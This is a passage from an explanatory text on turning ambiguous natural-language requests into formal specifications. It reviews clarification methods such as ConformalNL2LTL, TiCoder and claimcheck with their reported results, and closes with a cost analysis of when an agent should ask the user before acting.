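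Asking questions does not help by itself. On STL-DivEn, all five general-purpose models in the study did slightly worse when they asked questions than when they did not. They were probably asking about the wrong sentences. On a test set of ambiguous and unambiguous requirements, they told the two apart with 43% to 55% accuracy, compared with 72% for computer science students and 93% for ClarifySTL's classifier. The classifier had an advantage, because GPT-4o created the ambiguous sentences in both its training data and the test set by rewriting clear ones.

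The people who answered the questions also had at least three years' experience with signal temporal logic, and the requirements came from the benchmarks. The study therefore does not show how well the dialogue works for someone who has their own goal and has never seen a formula.

### Asking only when the model is unsure

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose a success rate, such as 95%, and asks for help only as often as that rate requires. It builds a formula one symbol at a time. At each step it queries GPT-4o ten times for the next symbol (an operator or a basic condition) and uses the share of answers that agree as a rough measure of confidence.

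The system first calibrates that share on tasks with known formulas, because the share is not a probability of being right. For each task, it finds the lowest share that the correct symbol received at any step and subtracts it from 1. A task scores 0.7 if that lowest share was three of ten answers. With 200 calibration tasks and a target of 95%, the system sets q to the 191st smallest score, since ⌈201 × 0.95⌉ = 191. When it translates a new sentence, it keeps every symbol with a share of at least 1 − q.

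Suppose q is 0.7, and GPT-4o answers "eventually" six times and "until" four times. Both pass the threshold of 0.3, so the system puts the same question to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and keeps only the symbols that pass for both. If several remain, it asks the user to choose. (The calibration scores use the lower share from the two models.)

This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that the finished formula is correct with at least the chosen probability, on these assumptions:

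- The new task comes from the same distribution as the calibration tasks.
- The user picks the correct symbol whenever it is among the choices.
- The settings, such as the number of answers per step, stay the same.

The researchers calibrated the system on robot delivery tasks, then tested it on more delivery tasks and on unfamiliar ones, such as relaying messages and greeting people.

| Target | Correct on delivery tasks | Needed the user's help | Correct on unfamiliar tasks | Needed the user's help |
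|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% | 3.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% | 4% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% | 6% |

On delivery tasks, the results matched the targets apart from small sampling errors, and the system asked very few questions. Without the second model, between 30% and 36.5% of formulas needed the user's help. On unfamiliar tasks, the system got 15% to 20% of the formulas wrong but asked about only 3.5% to 6% of them, so its confidence was no longer a good guide to when it needed help.

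Even on familiar tasks, the guarantee holds only on average. A system could meet a 95% target while getting most long instructions wrong, if long instructions are rare. The user also has to choose the next symbol of a formula, which is hard for anyone who does not know temporal logic.

For ambiguous sentences, the guarantee is that the formula matches the reading of whoever supplied the calibration answers. One instruction in the dataset is to avoid region 5 until reaching street 4 "while" delivering a pass. This could mean that the robot may start the delivery at any time, or only once it has reached street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the first reading because it matched what they had meant, and counted the second as an error. They acknowledge that a user who reads such sentences differently may see lower accuracy.

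### Asking about examples

Students in the studies of temporal logic were much better at judging examples than at writing formulas. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a programming tool that relies on examples.

Lahiri illustrates the problem with the request to remove duplicates from a list. Given [1,2,3,2,4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that occurs more than once and return [1,3,4]. Suppose a model writes ten programs, six of the first kind and four of the second. An example with the input [1,2,3] would be useless, because all ten return the same list. TiCoder looks for inputs on which the programs differ, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right:

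remove_duplicates([1,2,3,2,4]) == [1,2,3,4]?

The system discards the four programs that fail if the user says yes, and the other six if the user says no. This input distinguishes between programs in the same way that a separating history distinguishes between formulas. TiCoder scores each example by dividing the size of the smaller group of programs by that of the larger, here 4/6 ≈ 0.67. An even split scores 1 because either answer eliminates half the programs.

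If all ten programs keep one copy of each number, no example distinguishes them, and the system has no way to identify which question matters. Fushimi and colleagues' method would not help with this request either, because the ambiguity is in a phrase's meaning, not in the grammar.

The researchers tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, nine of them from academia. Each participant did three tasks, using a different assistant for each. In every task, they had to find the correct program among five suggestions or report that none was correct.

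| Assistant | Correct evaluations | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 s | 45 |
| First asks whether two examples are right | 84% | 284 s | 28 |
| First asks the user to write the output for two inputs | 64% | 254 s | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% and the differences in time are not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental load. The researchers had picked examples that would each eliminate one or two wrong programs, so the study shows the effect of good examples but doesn't measure how often a model finds them.

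Writing an output is riskier than judging one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6], every participant who saw the proposed answer 0 accepted it. When participants had to supply the answer, half wrote 3. A wrong answer makes the system discard all the correct programs. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that users must be able to skip a question. They also warn that some participants might have accepted 3 if the assistant had proposed it.

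A larger test used a simulated user who consulted a reference program and never made mistakes. On 427 short Python tasks, one version of GPT-4 was right 67.1% of the time without questions, 81.6% after one yes-or-no question and 83.7% after five. Most of the gain came from the first question. Real users make mistakes, so these figures are an upper limit for them. The models tested are also now old.

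### From single examples to complete specifications

Lahiri uses the name "intent formalization" for the translation of informal intentions into specifications that a program can check. Each example that a TiCoder user approves is already a small specification of this kind. Lahiri describes a range:

| Specification | For "remove duplicates" | What a program does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | [1,2,3,2,4] gives [1,2,3,4] | Runs the code on this input |
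| Code contract | An assertion that no number occurs twice in the result | Checks it each time the code runs |
| Logical contract | The same condition, stated for every possible input | Tries to prove that the code always satisfies it |
| Domain-specific language | A complete description of the result | Generates the code from it |

Even partial specifications are useful. In a benchmark of real bugs in Java projects, language models wrote conditions that functions' results should satisfy, and these caught one bug in eight. A system called 3DGen produced more complete specifications by translating the written standards for 20 network formats into a specialised language, from which a compiler generated provably correct parsers. This prevents the code from deviating from the specification, but someone still has to check that the specification matches the standard.

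Lahiri calls a specification sound if it is weak enough to accept correct results, and complete if it is strong enough to reject incorrect ones. Both properties can be tested before anyone writes code to meet the specification. To test soundness, a program checks whether the specification accepts pairs of inputs and correct outputs. To test completeness, it alters the outputs and counts how many of the altered pairs the specification rejects.

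Suppose the person wants one copy of each number, so the correct outputs are [1,2,3,4] for the input [1,2,3,2,4] and [1,2] for the input [1,2]. We replace the first output in turn with the empty list, [1,2,3] and [1,2,2,3,4].

| Specification | Correct pairs accepted | Altered outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| The result is shorter than the input | 1 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
| No number occurs twice in the result | 2 of 2 | 1 of 3 |
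| The same, and the result contains exactly the numbers that occur in the input | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 |

The top specification is too weak, and it is also too strong because it rejects a list that had no duplicates to begin with. The middle one is too weak but not too strong. The bottom one passes both tests, but it would also accept [4,3,2,1]. We missed this because the tests can catch only the errors that their examples and alterations expose, and we never altered the order.

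Automated tests can find errors in a specification that experts miss. GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, and expert reviewers labelled it "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both arrays, without repetition, but it did not require the result to include every common element. A program that always returned an empty list would therefore have satisfied it. An automated completeness test found the omission.

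The same tests work for goals if we replace the pairs with histories. A goal for moving the three reports should accept a history that ends in AAA and reject one that ends in AAB. But someone has to label the histories, and if the request is ambiguous, only the person who made it can label them.

### Translating the formula back

Another way to catch a mistranslation is to translate the formula back into English and compare the result with the request. A model that sees both texts may assume that the formula means what the request says. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides the work between two models. One restates the formal text in plain English without seeing the request, and the other compares this restatement with the request without seeing the formal text.

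In one example, the request is to remove the front element of an array. The restatement describes a result that contains every element except the last, so comparing it with the request reveals the mistake. The method could also catch the faulty goal that leaves r3's original in the working folder, since an accurate restatement would mention the originals of r1 and r2 but not r3's. It might also have caught the wrong formula that ClarifySTL produced after its user answered both questions correctly.

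The researchers tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of a request and a formal text. The formal texts were either program specifications in Dafny or mathematical statements in Lean, Isabelle or Rocq. About 57% of the pairs matched. Many of the matching texts included harmless edits, so that a model could not score well just by detecting edits. The score is the average of the share of mismatches the method detects and the share of matching pairs it accepts.

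| Language | One model sees both texts | The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and typical errors | claimcheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 84.0% | 88.9% | 93.1% |
| Isabelle | 81.5% | 85.3% | 91.3% |
| Rocq | 79.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% |
| Lean | 79.7% | 83.2% | 87.9% |

In Dafny, claimcheck detected 94.5% of the mismatches and wrongly rejected about 8% of the matching pairs. In Lean, it detected 88.4% and wrongly rejected about 13%. A single model with the list detected 95.9% of the Lean mismatches but wrongly rejected about 30% of the matching pairs. Someone who cares much more about missed errors than about false alarms might prefer the single model.

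The method detected 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer mismatches when the restating model could see the request. But its advantage over a single model depends on how good the comparing model is. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, a single model with the list came within a point of a version of claimcheck that also showed the formal text to the comparing model. The mismatches were also made by altering correct pairs, and Amster and colleagues acknowledge that many were easy to spot.

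Translating back can't resolve an ambiguity in the request. "Keeps one copy of each number" and "drops every number that occurs more than once" are both reasonable readings of removing duplicates, so the model comparing the restatement with the request could accept either. The person would have to read the restatement and notice that it describes the wrong reading.

### When to ask and when to act

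Suppose someone asks the agent to copy report r1 to the archive, but there are two archives, one for the team and one for the whole company. The agent assigns a probability of 0.7 that the person means the team archive and 0.3 that they mean the company archive. The penalty is 10 if the copy is missing from the intended archive and 1 for asking a question. Copying the report to both archives adds a penalty of 0.5 compared with copying it to one.

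| What the agent does | Cost if the person means the team archive | Cost if the person means the company archive | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy to the team archive | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Copy to the company archive | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Ask, then copy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Copy to both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Copying to both is best, and asking comes next. If copying to both is impossible, the agent should ask unless the likelier reading has a probability above 0.9. In general, if the likelier reading has probability p, a wrong run costs L and a question costs c, the agent should ask when

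(1 − p) × L > c.

If a mistake carries a penalty of 2, the left-hand side is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the agent should act on the likelier reading. If the penalty is 100, as for destroying a report, the agent should ask unless p is above 0.99.

This assumes that the person always answers correctly. If they choose the wrong archive 10% of the time, the average loss from asking is 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2. At 20%, asking is no better than guessing.

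The calculation also assumes that the agent has thought of every reading. If the person may have meant a third archive with probability m, copying to the first two has an expected loss of 0.5 + 10m. The open question "which archive?" still has a loss of 1, so it is better once m exceeds 0.05. And if the probabilities are really parser scores, or confidence measured on different tasks, the calculation may look precise and still lead to a bad choice.

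To find out whether one plan can satisfy both readings, the agent can give the planner the goal φ₁ ∧ φ₂. Sometimes one reading entails the other, as in the sentence about avoiding A, and any plan for the stricter reading is then enough. There may be no such plan, for either of these reasons:

- The readings contradict each other. If "archive the reports" can mean copying them or moving them, the agent must end in BBB or AAA and cannot do both. Similarly, no output for [1,2,3,2,4] satisfies both readings of "remove duplicates".
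- The readings are compatible, but the available actions cannot satisfy both. The agent may have no permission to write to the company archive, or every route to B and C may pass through A.

A plan that satisfies both formulas can also be worse than a guess. Suppose the person asks the agent to delete the draft, and there are two files called "draft". Deleting both satisfies each reading's formula, but it certainly destroys a file the person never asked to delete. Each formula is missing the unstated condition that the other file survives. With that condition added, no plan can satisfy both formulas, and the agent has to ask which file the person meant.
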